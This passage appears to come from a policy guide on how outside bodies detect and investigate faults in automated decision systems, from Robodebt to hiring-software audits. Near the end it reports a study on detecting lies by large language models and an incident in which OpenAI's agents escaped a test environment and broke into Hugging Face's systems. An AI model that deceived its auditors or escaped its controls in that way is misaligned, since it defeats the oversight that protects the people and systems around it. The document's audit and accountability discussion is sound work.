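Before Robodebt, officials checked about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year by hand. The new scheme started with 866,857 possible overpayments. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact, and a person who didn't respond could get a debt calculated by averaging. The designers had left the compliance division's phone number off the letters to push people online, which also removed an easy way to complain.

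Government lawyers were the first to see the problem with robodebt, warning in late 2014 that its averaging might not be lawful. Outside the government, complaints grew after the online system opened in September 2016. Louise Macleod, a former official at the Commonwealth Ombudsman, which handles complaints about federal agencies, told the Royal Commission that social security complaints had almost doubled and that this triggered an investigation. InDaily's *Surge in Centrelink robodebt complaints a ‘red flag’ for watchdog* (2023) recounts that the Ombudsman's 2017 report identified flaws but did not call the averaging unlawful, and that the government used the report to defend the scheme.

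In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the appeals tribunal, ruled that debts based on averaging were unlawful, The Canberra Times reports. He went on to make four more such rulings. The government of the day neither appealed nor changed its policy, according to Bill Shorten, a minister in the government that followed, in *Transcript by The Hon Bill Shorten MP*. The tribunal held its first-level hearings in private, as the Federal Court of Australia's *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* notes, so other people with the same kind of debt had little chance of hearing about a win.

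Someone in the department could have read and compared the tribunal's rulings on averaging. The New Daily (2023) reported in January that the manager of the department's appeals branch had told the Royal Commission that 400 staff could not read all 13,000 tribunal decisions a year. That is about 33 decisions per person a year, though the staff also had other work.

The government stopped raising debts on averaged income alone in November 2019, according to a summary of the report by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. That was more than three years after the online launch and 32 months after Carney's first ruling. By then the government had wrongly recovered over $750 million from 381,000 people (The New Daily, 2023).

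### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax office stopped childcare allowance for whole groups of parents on suspicion of fraud, often before it had checked them individually. Parents could have to repay a full year's allowance because of a small administrative error. Bouwmeester (2023), in *System failure in the digital welfare state*, gives an estimate of 26,000 people wrongly treated as deliberate frauds. Marriages broke up and families lost their homes, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024).

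Early signs reached the government years before it acted. *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of an inquiry by the Dutch House of Representatives, records that in August 2013 officials called full repayment a harsh penalty for uninformed parents. The responsible minister received letters from and on behalf of affected parents in December 2013 and June 2014.

One lawyer eventually connected the cases. In February 2016 she complained to the National Ombudsman about delays in seven objections she had filed for three clients, and pointed out that the tax office had stopped the allowance of all 232 families who used the same childminding agency. The Ombudsman's investigators reported in *Geen powerplay maar fair play* (van den Berg, Alhadjri and Mulder, 2017) that parents had filed 390 objections and that the tax office had missed the legal deadline on 41% of them, by an average of 18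 months. A count of successful objections leaves out those still waiting, so a growing backlog is worth treating as a signal too. In Michigan, the backlog of appeals peaked at more than 26,000 a few months before the state stopped its automated findings.

The Ombudsman had traced the problem from three clients to 232 families, but the minister in charge regarded the affair as isolated and began to doubt this only in March 2019. Further reports showed that the problem was wider in March 2020, more than six years after the first letters.

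Appeals gave false reassurance in this case because, until October 2019, the courts accepted the rule that a parent could lose the whole allowance over a small error. A low rate of overturned decisions would have shown that the tax office was following the rule, but not whether the rule was fair.

Complaints also did not reveal part of the problem. From at least March 2016 to October 2018, a self-learning model that selected applications for extra checks used Dutch citizenship as one of its indicators. The Dutch data protection authority ruled in 2020 that this was discriminatory. Parents could see the demands for money, but not why the model had selected them. The model does not explain everything, however, since the Ombudsman's report traces the action against the 232 families to tips about misuse and a specialist fraud team's analysis.

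### What insiders can add

In all three cases somebody inside government had doubts early on. In Michigan the agency defended MiDAS despite internal warnings, according to IEEE Spectrum. In Australia lawyers advised that averaging might conflict with the law, but the proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 did not mention averaging and falsely said that the way officials assessed income would not change. An outside body with both the legal advice and the proposal would hardly have needed complaints to notice the problem.

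A whistleblower can supply that kind of evidence, but it still needs checking. An employee may know one part of a system well and misunderstand the rest, and a memo records what its writer believed at the time. The treatment of Michigan's judges suggests why more people don't come forward, so a lack of whistleblowers is weak evidence that a system works.

### Signs in 2026 and where to look them up

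The same difficulties appear in current cases. Britain's Joint Committee on Human Rights took evidence from July 2025 and reported in September 2026. It heard about AI that flags workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause, and about prisoner profiling that disproportionately affects Black and minority ethnic people. A worker who gets an unjustified warning may well complain, but a prisoner sees only his own risk score, so statistics are much more likely than complaints to reveal racial bias in the scoring.

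The inquiry collected signs of problems through more than 70 written submissions and ten hearings. This evidence comes mostly from people and groups who follow the subject, and it can't show how common a fault is. The committee also found that no single British body co-ordinates the regulation of AI, so complaints about one product could be spread across several regulators, each of which sees only a few.

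Public incident databases partly fill that gap. Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database. Submissions go into a queue for editors, who follow a published guide. The editors group reports about the same events under one numbered incident and record who was harmed and which system was involved. MiDAS is incident 373, with 14 reports. One is Michigan Radio's *State Supreme Court says victims of jobless benefits system failure can seek* (2022), a news story about a lawsuit that could cover up to 40,000 people.

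The number of reports therefore measures press coverage and is a poor guide to how many people a system harmed. Editors can check that a source exists and describes an AI incident, but they can't open the state's case files. The database is more useful for checking whether a system has caused trouble elsewhere. That matters for a product like MiDAS, which, according to Kohl, became the basis for software sold to other states.

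Inioluwa Deborah Raji proposed that the United States set up a national incident reporting system to help decide which AI systems to audit first (Stanford HAI, *Radical Proposal*, 2021).

### Sorting the signals

An outside body that has collected complaints and rulings has to decide whether they justify a proper test. Events in Michigan in the spring of 2015 show how it could do this.

1. Group the signals by system and type of decision, and remove duplicates. Fraud findings belong in a separate pile from other benefit disputes. Judges upheld 21% of the agency's non-fraud decisions and only 8% of its fraud findings, and a combined figure would have hidden the difference. Decisions made by the computer alone also need separating from those that an investigator handled.

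2. Look for a common cause. Ask each person for the decision letter and the records behind it, then redo the calculation. If dividing a quarter's pay by 13 reproduces the state's figures in ten cases out of 12, there is a specific fault to test for. If every case went wrong differently, the cause may be ordinary carelessness, or the grouping may be too broad.

3. Estimate the scale, using figures that don't depend on who complained. If 27,000 fraud cases were five times the usual number, a typical year had about 5,400, which leaves 21,600 unexplained. The full review later reversed about 44,000 findings from a 23-month period, or roughly 23,000 a year. The two counts cover different periods and cases, so the close match is partly luck, but the estimate was clearly good enough to act on. Michigan's agency now runs regular reports on such spikes itself, and has since caught a programming error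 that opened too many fraud cases, according to a letter quoted by Feathers, in *Michigan UIA notification of Integrity Data Hub error*.

4. Decide whether to test. A likely cause, serious harm to each person and a large number of people all favour going ahead, and serious harm can justify a test even when the numbers are small. If the signs are too weak, keep the file and write down what would reopen it, such as five more complaints with the same miscalculation. If the body has no legal power to get the records it needs, it can pass the file to one that does.

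## Which bodies can investigate, and what access they can get

To investigate a suspected fault, a body needs access to the AI system or its decisions. How much access it can get depends largely on the type of body. Powers vary between countries, so the table shows what is typical.

| Body | What it can compel | Who pays it | Good at finding | Usual blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sector regulators | Records and answers from the firms they supervise, often with inspections | Taxpayers, or levies on the industry | Breaches that recur across many firms | Products sold across several sectors; harms its own rules don't cover |
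| Data protection authorities | Personal data, documents and, in the EU, entry to premises | Taxpayers, or fees from organisations that hold data | Improper use of personal details, such as nationality | Unequal results from data the company used lawfully |
| Equality bodies | Documents and answers, usually after opening a formal investigation | Taxpayers | Discrimination, including the unintended kind | Errors that hit every group equally |
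| Public audit offices | Almost any record of the government bodies they audit | Taxpayers, through the legislature | Failures in public systems | Private companies; whether a policy is fair |
| Hired auditors | Nothing beyond their contract | Usually the company they examine | Faults that only internal material reveals | Questions the client left out |
| Consumer groups | Usually nothing | Members, donors and grants | Faults that ordinary users can reproduce, such as price differences | Decisions users never see |
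| Journalists | Public records, through information laws | Readers, advertisers and donors | Harm to individuals; leaked documents | Small gaps that show only in large numbers |
| Academics | Very little, apart from platform data in the EU | Universities and grants, sometimes industry | Small gaps that need careful statistics | Urgent cases, and companies that refuse to share data |
| Courts | Documents, data and sworn testimony | Taxpayers and the parties | What a company knew and did | Faults nobody sues over, and cases that settle early |

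Investigations often pass from one kind of body to another. In the Evolv case, the FTC had the power to compel the company to provide information, which researchers and reporters did not.

A body with wide powers may still investigate narrowly, because the law sets the question the body must answer. GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a notice from the US Congress's audit office, reviews the new federal lending rule discussed below. GAO's task was to check whether the bureau had followed the required procedural steps, so the notice doesn't show whether the rule will let biased lending go unnoticed.

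### What each level of access can settle

Suppose a retail chain screens job applicants with software, and several women suspect that it scores women lower. An outside body investigating this could have any of four levels of access.

An investigating body with access only to a hiring tool's public interface can submit two applications that are identical except that one has a man's name and the other a woman's. If the woman's version repeatedly does worse, the name affects the outcome. This test would not show how many real applicants lost out, because the body doesn't know who applies or what their CVs contain. Many hiring tools also show their scores only to the employer, so the body can compare only invitations and rejections.

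Outcome records, which list real cases and the decision on each, can show how large the gap between groups is. If the records cover 20,000 job applications and include each applicant's sex, the body can compare how often men and women passed. It still can't tell from the records whether the software caused the gap or whether men and women applied for different jobs. It also can't tell which rejections were mistakes unless somebody has established the correct answers.

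Investigators can learn from documents and staff what the company knew, which version of the software was running, and why a particular factor was included. In the Robodebt case, documents would have revealed the government's early legal doubts. This evidence still needs checking, as a whistleblower's account does.

Access to the model's internals lets an examiner see the intermediate calculations between the input and the result, which can help show how the model reaches its answers or whether it pursues an aim that its answers don't reveal. It doesn't replace the other levels of access, because an examiner who has the complete model but no applicant records can't tell how many women the shops turned away.

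In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (November 2026), Goyal, Cen and Ho compared three resources: access to a system's internals, the number of queries an auditor can make, and computing power. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors, gave them different mixtures of the three, and scored their answers against the known truth.

For the first task they built 1,650 small classifiers, programs that sort cases into two classes, and had the artificial auditor estimate the gap between each program's average predictions for two groups. When the auditor had reasonable computing power, more queries (the range was 4 to 100) cut its average error by 4 to 10 percentage points. Access to the internals cut the error by only 1 to 3 points. This makes sense because the gap is calculated from the program's outputs, which are already visible from outside.

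The same applies to the shops. If about half of all applicants get through, results for 50 men and 50 women measure the gap between their pass rates to within about 20 percentage points either way. With 1,000 of each, the margin falls to about four points. Inspecting the software would not reduce this margin.

The result was very different when the developer might be cheating. In the second task, the developer sometimes answered a query with the model's real response to a different input, much as a lender under audit might report the decision on a more convenient applicant. Goyal and colleagues measured how often the auditor ranked a manipulated answer as more suspicious than an honest one. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An auditor that saw only yes-or-no predictions scored about 0.5 no matter how many queries or how much computing power it had. Seeing the model's raw score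 added 0.08 on average, and seeing the internal layers added about 0.11 more in total. With full access, the auditor therefore averaged roughly 0.7 and still missed a good deal.

The third task was to detect lies by four large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots. Seeing one of a model's internal layers helped the auditor a lot, and seeing more added little. With 3,000 transcripts and no internal layers, the auditor scored 0.90. With one layer, it scored 0.92 using only 100 transcripts and 0.98 using all 3,000. But it had learned to recognise one type of lie. With the most data and full access, its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on types it had not trained on, and more access sometimes made the result worse.

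These results come from laboratory experiments, which didn't cover outcome records or interviews with staff. The classifiers in the first two tasks had only five inputs each and learned from invented data, and a better auditing method might achieve more with the same access. Still, an outside body can use the results when negotiating access. If a vendor refuses to open its model and the question is whether two groups get different results, the body can probably accept the refusal and ask for more queries or records instead. If it suspects that the vendor is doctoring the answers, more answers from the same vendor won't help, so it needs the model's internals or outside evidence to check against, such as the decision letters that applicants received.

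Vendors have reasons to resist outside access other than hiding faults. Access to a model's internals can expose trade secrets and personal data, and even ordinary query access can let a rival copy some of the model's abilities.

### Inspection powers and information requests

A regulator with inspection powers can investigate a company without its consent. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, a national authority can order a company to provide information and can enter its premises. The Dutch authority found that the childcare model used citizenship, which the parents had been unable to find out.

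An inspector's choice of what to request matters nearly as much as the power to request it. An inspector who asks for "the algorithm" may receive thousands of lines of code that explain very little. Inspectors can usually learn more from the decision log (with one row per case), the dates each version of the model was in use, and any internal tests that compared groups.

People without inspection powers can use freedom of information laws to request records from public bodies. For example, a journalist can ask a benefits office for its contract with the AI system's vendor, its error counts and its test results. These laws generally don't cover private companies directly, and public bodies can often withhold a vendor's trade secrets.

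The GDPR also gives each person a right to their own data and to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. A mobile phone company refused an Austrian woman a contract of about €10 a month after an automated credit check. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of how the check had used her data, though not necessarily to the algorithm itself. If the company claims trade secrecy, an authority or court has to weigh that interest against her right to an explanation.

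A consumer group could ask 500 members to request their data from the company and share the replies. This would give the group a small set of outcome records without the company's agreement. The members would not be a random sample, so the records would be more useful for finding out which details the system uses than for measuring the size of a gap in outcomes.

### Researcher access under the EU Digital Services Act

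The EU's Digital Services Act gives academics a stronger right to data than they have almost anywhere else. The right covers the largest online platforms and search engines, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A researcher applies to a national regulator and has to show independence from commercial interests, disclose who funds the work, explain why the data is necessary and keep it secure. The research must concern the broad risks that platforms create in the EU, such as harm to fundamental rights. If the regulator approves the application, it requests the data from the platform. The platform then has 15 days to object that it doesn't hold the data or that access would seriously endanger security or trade secrets. If it objects, it must suggest an alternative.

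The detailed rules for this procedure came into force on 29 October 2025. A separate part of the Act covers data already public on a platform. In December 2025 the European Commission fined the social network X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to such data.

Researchers' right of access depends on the size of the platform, and it does not cover many systems that make decisions about people. A researcher could ask how LinkedIn, which is on the EU's list of very large platforms, distributes job adverts to men and women. But screening software that an employer buys and runs on its own applicants is not a platform, so the researcher would need another way to get access.

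### Court disclosure in Mobley v. Workday

A lawsuit can force the disclosure of information that no applicant could get alone. In Derek Mobley's case, a Workday witness testified about how many applications pass through the company's recruiting product. Dayton's BIN 1340 (2026) reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* that the plaintiffs cite that testimony for their 2024 totals of more than 356 million applications and 27 million job offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. That rate gives some idea of how unusual a long run of rejections is, but it averages over very different jobs and doesn't separate employers that used the AI features from those that did not.

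The claims have largely survived so far. Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reports that in June 2026 Judge Rita Lin let claims under California law proceed because Workday is headquartered there. In July she denied the company an early appeal of her ruling that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law.

On 14 September the plaintiffs asked the judge to certify the case as a class action, which would let a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. The proposed classes cover race, sex, age and disability. The plaintiffs allege that Workday's AI repeats old biases because Workday trains it on employers' existing workforces, which Workday disputes.

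Workday filed its opposition on 10 November. According to Bot Mutiny, the company argues that the classes would include millions of applicants to hundreds of employers over six years. It also argues that the case concerns three different features. Candidate Skills Match compares a CV with a job posting, Spotlight measures how well an application fits the vacancy, and Fetch finds past applicants for recruiters. Two companies built them, using different data. Workday adds that the plaintiffs' expert declined to give an opinion on whether the software caused any disparity.

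The point about three features has some force, since a combined measure of bias could hide a fault in one of them. Dividing the records by feature could reveal such a fault. But if Judge Lin decides after the March 2027 hearing that the applicants must sue separately, few of them could afford to analyse hundreds of employers' records.

Disclosure is also slow. The hearing will come four years after Mobley sued, and Workday says the plaintiffs still have no data on age. Much of what the parties exchange may stay confidential, so other outside bodies can't count on learning from it.

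### Negotiated agreements

Companies sometimes voluntarily give researchers access, and the terms can determine what the researchers may publish. The Stanford researchers who studied pymetrics had an agreement that gave the company no veto over publication, so they were free to contradict the company's own audits.

OpenAI's agreement with outside investigators in 2026 was much more restrictive. Its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the only external investigation, described by Goyal and colleagues, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed beforehand. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. California's law on reporting serious AI incidents did not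 apply, because its definition of an incident is limited mainly to events such as death, injury and catastrophic risk.

The investigators may still have learned more in six days inside the company than they would have in months outside it. But a reader can't tell whether the fixed questions or the redactions left out something important. Before signing such an agreement, an outside body should at least settle who chooses the questions, whether it can run its own tests, what the company may remove, and whether the investigators can state in the report that something is missing.

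If a company can withdraw access, an evaluator may be free to publish today but unable to repeat the test next year. Researchers who rely on a company's resources may also avoid findings that could make them lose access, even if nobody tells them to. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) studied 12 African projects that evaluated AI systems. The groups that designed their own tests but did not control the computers, funding or model access never achieved more than partial independence.

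### Legal risks for uninvited testers

Ordinary testing methods can violate a company's terms of use if the tester has no agreement with the company. Checking a job site for discrimination may require fictitious applicants, and checking prices may require software that collects thousands of web pages. Many companies' terms forbid both.

US courts have removed part of the legal risk for outside researchers. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal court in Washington held that academics who planned to test job websites with fictitious profiles would not violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, by breaking the sites' terms. Companies can still sue testers for breach of contract or close their accounts. In 2021 Facebook closed the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political adverts with the help of volunteers.

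Adan and colleagues note that researchers who probe AI models still risk losing access or facing legal threats, and point to a 2024 proposal by Longpre and colleagues for a safe harbour. Under it, AI companies would promise not to sue people or close their accounts for research done in good faith and disclosed responsibly. Someone who wants to misuse a model could claim to be a researcher, but the company also has an interest in calling an unwelcome test misuse. An independent body, such as a university, could therefore vouch for researchers or hear their appeals. A voluntary promise is quicker to obtain than a law, but the company can withdraw it. A law would protect researchers more firmly and could also cover hiring and pricing systems whose owners would not volunteer.

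### The 2026 US credit rule

Access is of little use if no authority has a reason to investigate, and US federal agencies now have fewer legal reasons to do so. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act's ban on discrimination in lending, had referred since 1977 to an "effects test" that applied disparate impact to lending. Under that test, a lender could defend a practice that fell more heavily on a protected group only if it had a legitimate business reason and there was no reasonable, less harmful alternative.

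The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which is responsible for the regulation, removed that test in April 2026. Its *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) took effect on 21 July, and the regulation now states that the Act contains no effects test. The National Consumer Law Center, which opposes the change, sets out the new wording in its analysis *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*. Under that wording, a neutral criterion breaks the law only if it works as a proxy for a protected trait and someone designed or applied it intending to favour or disadvantage people on that basis.

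The CFPB will no longer use statistical analysis of gaps in outcomes between groups under the Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026). Suppose a car lender's model marks down people who have moved house often, and refuses 30% of Black applicants and 15% of white applicants. Under the old rule, a federal examiner who found that gap could ask the lender to justify the criterion. Now the examiner needs evidence of intent, which may not exist for a machine-learning model because no person chose the criterion.

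The CFPB's main reason is the statute's wording, which it considers more important than people's reliance on the old rule. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the rest of the government on law, agreed in an opinion of 12 June. According to a summary by de Kervor and Levine, lawyers who criticise the changes, the Office argues that the Act forbids a lender to "discriminate against any applicant" but lacks phrases such as "otherwise adversely affect", which appears in the employment law and refers to results.

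Consumer Finance Monitor, a publication for the lending industry, adds the practical reasons that lenders had faced scrutiny even where nobody intended to discriminate, and that they can now plan around a clearer standard and adopt advanced models with more confidence. It also argues lenders can focus on "actual discriminatory outcomes rather than theoretical ones". That is an odd argument for this rule, since the effects test examined outcomes.

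NCLC replies that regulators and courts had read the Act the other way for about 50 years, and that Congress amended it several times without objecting. A Senate report from the 1970s said the test should apply to credit. Critics also argue that lenders' growing use of complex models makes unintended bias more likely and harder to spot. The missing phrase supports the government's reading, but the Senate report counts against it, and the Supreme Court has never decided the question. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* says it is unclear whether courts will accept the CFPB's reading.

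Two lawsuits may provide an answer. The National Fair Housing Alliance has asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the rule, arguing, among other things, that the CFPB allowed only 32 days for comments and responded to them inadequately. The CFPB received about 64,500 comments, mostly opposed, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*. On 29 October the National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development group sued in Boston's federal district, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, Rouzer's (2026) announcement for the lawyers bringing the case.

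Some legal challenges to unintended discrimination in lending remain possible under the CFPB's rule. Borrowers can still bring disparate-impact claims over mortgages under the Fair Housing Act, because the Supreme Court approved such claims in 2015. Several states, including New York, New Jersey and California, have laws or regulations that cover unintended discrimination in lending. Private borrowers can also still argue that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act allows disparate-impact claims, though they now have to persuade a court that the CFPB is wrong.

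The biggest change is therefore in car loans, credit cards and personal loans. The regulation generally forbids lenders in these markets to ask for an applicant's race, so an outside body often has to estimate it from names and addresses. The CFPB kept the rules on storing records and on telling rejected applicants why, so a state regulator or a private plaintiff can still find records and stated reasons to examine.

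### The attack on the employment guidelines

In its other opinion, dated 9 June, the Justice Department attacked the EEOC's reading of Title VII. The Office of Legal Counsel (2026) included the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures among the things it called unconstitutional. Those guidelines contain the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that calls for scrutiny when one group's selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's rate.

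The government objects that the guidelines push employers into discriminating. According to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution*, an employer could be liable for unequal results whatever its probable intent. Suppose a test passes 60 of 100 white applicants and 40 of 100 Black applicants. The ratio is 0.67, and passing eight more Black applicants would bring it to 0.8. Supporters of the disparate-impact doctrine want the employer to switch to a test that predicts performance better, but the Justice Department fears that the employer would simply pass eight more people because of their race.

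The strength of the objection depends on how often employers take the second course, and on whether the law can prevent it without giving up the first. The opinion's solution is to treat disparate impact mainly as a way to detect hidden intent, and to presume that a hiring practice is related to the job unless it is irrational or arbitrary. Few software vendors would fail that test, since almost any model finds some pattern in its data.

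Opponents reply that the Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in 1971 and Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991, so a legal opinion from the executive branch can't remove it. Epstein Becker Green reports that Kalpana Kotagal, the EEOC's only Democratic appointee, had already criticised the agency's retreat because more employers now use AI tools that can contain biases.

The agency closed its pending disparate-impact charges in September 2025, before the opinion arrived, and has taken its 2023 guidance on AI off its website. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) noted that the agency had earlier supported Mobley in his case against Workday. An applicant with the same complaint can still file a charge and then sue, but shouldn't expect the agency to investigate the software's effects first.

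That moves the work to private plaintiffs, state agencies and cities such as New York, which requires audits of some hiring tools. The Uniform Guidelines also remain on the books, according to a lawyer quoted in SHRM's *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*, so employers have good reason to keep measuring selection rates. But private lawyers will mostly choose cases that could recover their costs, whereas the EEOC could investigate a whole industry without a paying client.

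### Later duties in the EU and divided oversight in Britain

The EU has kept its ban on indirect discrimination, which resembles disparate impact, but has delayed the rules that would make AI systems easier to inspect. Its AI Act requires vendors of "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring and in judging creditworthiness, to document how the systems work, test them, and build them to keep logs. An amendment in force since July 2026 moved the start of these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

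Supporters of the delay argued that companies needed technical standards that weren't ready. But until the delay ends, an inspector may ask for a log or test report that the Act does not yet require anyone to have. Data protection authorities can use their existing powers in the meantime, but those powers cover only records that already exist, so the authorities can't reconstruct decisions that nobody logged.

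No single body co-ordinates AI regulation in Britain, and one system can fall under several authorities. For example, three have a role if a bank's lending model seems to disadvantage women. The Financial Conduct Authority supervises the bank, the Information Commissioner deals with its use of personal data, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission enforces discrimination law, so each could reasonably expect another to act first.

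The Joint Committee on Human Rights called the legal position "patchy and confused" in September 2026. It asked the government for a dedicated AI Bill and a new regulator, along with bans on the most dangerous uses and strong penalties for companies whose systems damage people's rights. It also wants whoever is best able to prevent harm to be responsible for doing so, which would often be the vendor. A new regulator could follow one product across banks, employers and public services. But it would need years to hire staff and learn the sectors that existing regulators already know, so requiring those regulators to share complaints and agree who leads would probably help sooner.

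## Testing a system from outside without the company's help

Even if a company refuses to share its records, an outside body can test its system by using the product as the public does, for example by sending in CVs, looking up prices or buying advertising space. In this black-box test, it submits inputs chosen for comparison and records the results. It doesn't need the company's permission, although fictitious applicants and automated accounts may break the terms of use.

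### The procedure

Suppose the body investigating the retail chain's hiring software can use only the public application form and wants to know whether the software scores women lower.

1. Choose one trait and decide how to signal it. A first name can signal sex, but it may also suggest age, class or religion. Use many names for each group, because a test with one name each compares Emily with Greg rather than women with men.

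2. Build matched cases. The two versions of a CV should differ only in the name. The CVs should also be good enough to have a chance and weak enough to fail sometimes, since no gap can appear if every applicant gets through.

3. Randomise. Let chance decide which CV gets which name and which version goes first. If all the women's applications went out on a Friday evening, the timing could explain their results.

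4. Fix the outcome measure beforehand, in writing, along with the number of cases. "An invitation within 30 days" is a clear measure. A tester who instead checks 20 different outcomes afterwards should expect about one of them to show a "significant" gap by luck.

5. Repeat the test with different CVs, jobs and days. Running one CV through the software 1,000 times mainly shows how consistent the software is with that CV. Note the dates as well, because the vendor may update the product halfway through.

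6. Analyse the results as planned, and report the size of the gap with its margin of error, even if the gap is close to zero.

A test of factual accuracy follows similar steps but compares each answer with the correct one.

### How many cases a test needs

The number of cases depends mostly on the smallest gap worth finding. Testers usually accept a 5% chance of reporting a gap when there is none (5% significance) and want an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of the expected size (80% power). For two independent groups with selection rates p₁ and p₂, the number needed in each group is roughly:

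n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 comes from the two conventions. If employers invite 25% of men and 15% of women, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.315 ÷ 0.01, or about 250 applications per group. If the rates are 25% and 23%, it gives about 7,150 per group. Detecting a gap one-fifth the size therefore takes almost 29 times as many applications.

A small test that finds no gap between groups is weak evidence of fairness. With 250 applications per group, a tester would miss a real gap of two percentage points more than nine times in ten.

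Pairing can reduce these numbers a lot. In a paired test, both versions of a CV go to the same vacancy, so differences between vacancies no longer affect the comparison. Only pairs in which one version succeeds and the other fails reveal a gap. Suppose that out of every 100 pairs, both versions get an invitation in 10, only the man's does in 15, only the woman's does in 5, and neither does in 70. The rates are still 25% and 15%, but about 155 pairs are enough, which means 310 applications instead of 500.

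Software usually gives two nearly identical CVs the same result, so testing in pairs can reduce the required sample much more. If the software passes both CVs in 22 of every 100 pairs, only the man's in three and only the woman's in one, the pass rates are 25% for men and 23% for women. The tester would then need about 780 pairs instead of 7,150 applications per group. To get this benefit, the tester has to analyse the results as pairs, for example with McNemar's test, which compares the number of pairs where only the man's CV passed with the number where only the woman's did.

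Pairing doesn't reduce the number of tests needed if the two results in each pair are unrelated. A recruiter who receives two very similar CVs may also suspect a test, and one applicant may take an interview slot that the other would have had.

### The test of 108 large employers

The best model for an outside test comes from research on ordinary hiring. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), the economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 of the largest US companies. They assigned names at random and recorded whether the employer contacted the applicant. Distinctively Black names reduced the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points, from roughly 25% to 23%.

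The averages hid large differences between companies. The 20% of companies with the widest racial gaps accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Some companies favoured men and others favoured women, but there was no significant average gap, so a tester who looked only at the combined results would have concluded that sex made no difference.

The 83,000 applications were divided among 108 companies, so each company received about 770, or 385 for each race. Comparing two independent groups of that size reliably detects only gaps of about eight percentage points or more. The economists did single out 23 companies, using a method that limits the expected share of false accusations to 5%. But an outside body that wants to name one company should plan to send that company enough applications to detect a gap there.

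The study also could not show how each employer reached its decision. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, describe this as a general limit of fictitious-application studies. They reanalysed the 83,000 applications and found that applicants were rejected by every employer they applied to about as often as they would be if employers decided independently. Among employers using software from one vendor, pymetrics, this happened more often than expected by chance, a pattern that a test at one employer cannot reveal.

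### Test accounts, volunteers and bought advertisements

Paired applications suit systems that judge a document. For systems that choose what to show people, testers can use three other methods.

| Method | What it can prove | Main confounder |
|---|---|---|
| Paired test | Changing the signal changes the result | The signal may suggest more than the trait, as a name can suggest class |
| Accounts run by testers | An account's settings or behaviour change what it is shown | New accounts lack the history of real users, and may differ in location or timing |
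| Volunteers who share what they were shown | Real people get different results for the same request | Volunteers differ from each other in many ways at once |
| Advertisements bought to see who receives them | The platform delivers an advertisement mostly to one group | Who is online, and how much other advertisers bid to reach them |

Experiments with test accounts can show that a user's profile affects what a system displays without showing why. In an early experiment from 2015, Amit Datta, Michael Carl Tschantz and Anupam Datta set 1,000 automated browsers to "male" or "female" at random in Google's advertising settings and had them visit the same job websites. The male group saw an advertisement for help in finding highly paid executive jobs 1,852 times, and the female group saw it 318 times. Because the setting was assigned at random, it very probably caused the difference, but the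 researchers could not tell whether it did so through Google's software, the advertiser's choices or competing bids.

### Facebook's job advertisements

Testers who buy the advertisement themselves can rule out one of those explanations, because they know what targeting they asked for. In an experiment described in *Automated discrimination*, the Berlin-based research group AlgorithmWatch advertised six kinds of job in five European countries, targeting the advertisements only by location. In Germany, Facebook showed the advertisement for truck drivers to 4,864 men and 386 women, while it showed the one for childcare workers to 6,456 women and 258 men.

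Running the two advertisements at the same time controlled for the main confounder, because if more men had been online, or if women had cost more to reach, both advertisements should have skewed towards men.

The testers' own choices may have contributed to the gap, because the first experiment used pictures related to each job and the masculine form of every job title. When AlgorithmWatch varied the wording and image of a truck-driver advertisement in France, the audience depended mostly on the image.

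The campaign group Global Witness used more neutral material. It advertised real vacancies from the job site Indeed with gender-neutral pictures and wording, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*, an interview with a lawyer for the Dutch complainants. The only audience restriction it set was that people be adults who lived in the country or had recently been there, according to its *New evidence of Facebook's sexist algorithm* (2023). Facebook requires every advertiser to choose an objective, and Global Witness chose one that directed the advertisements to people likely to click.

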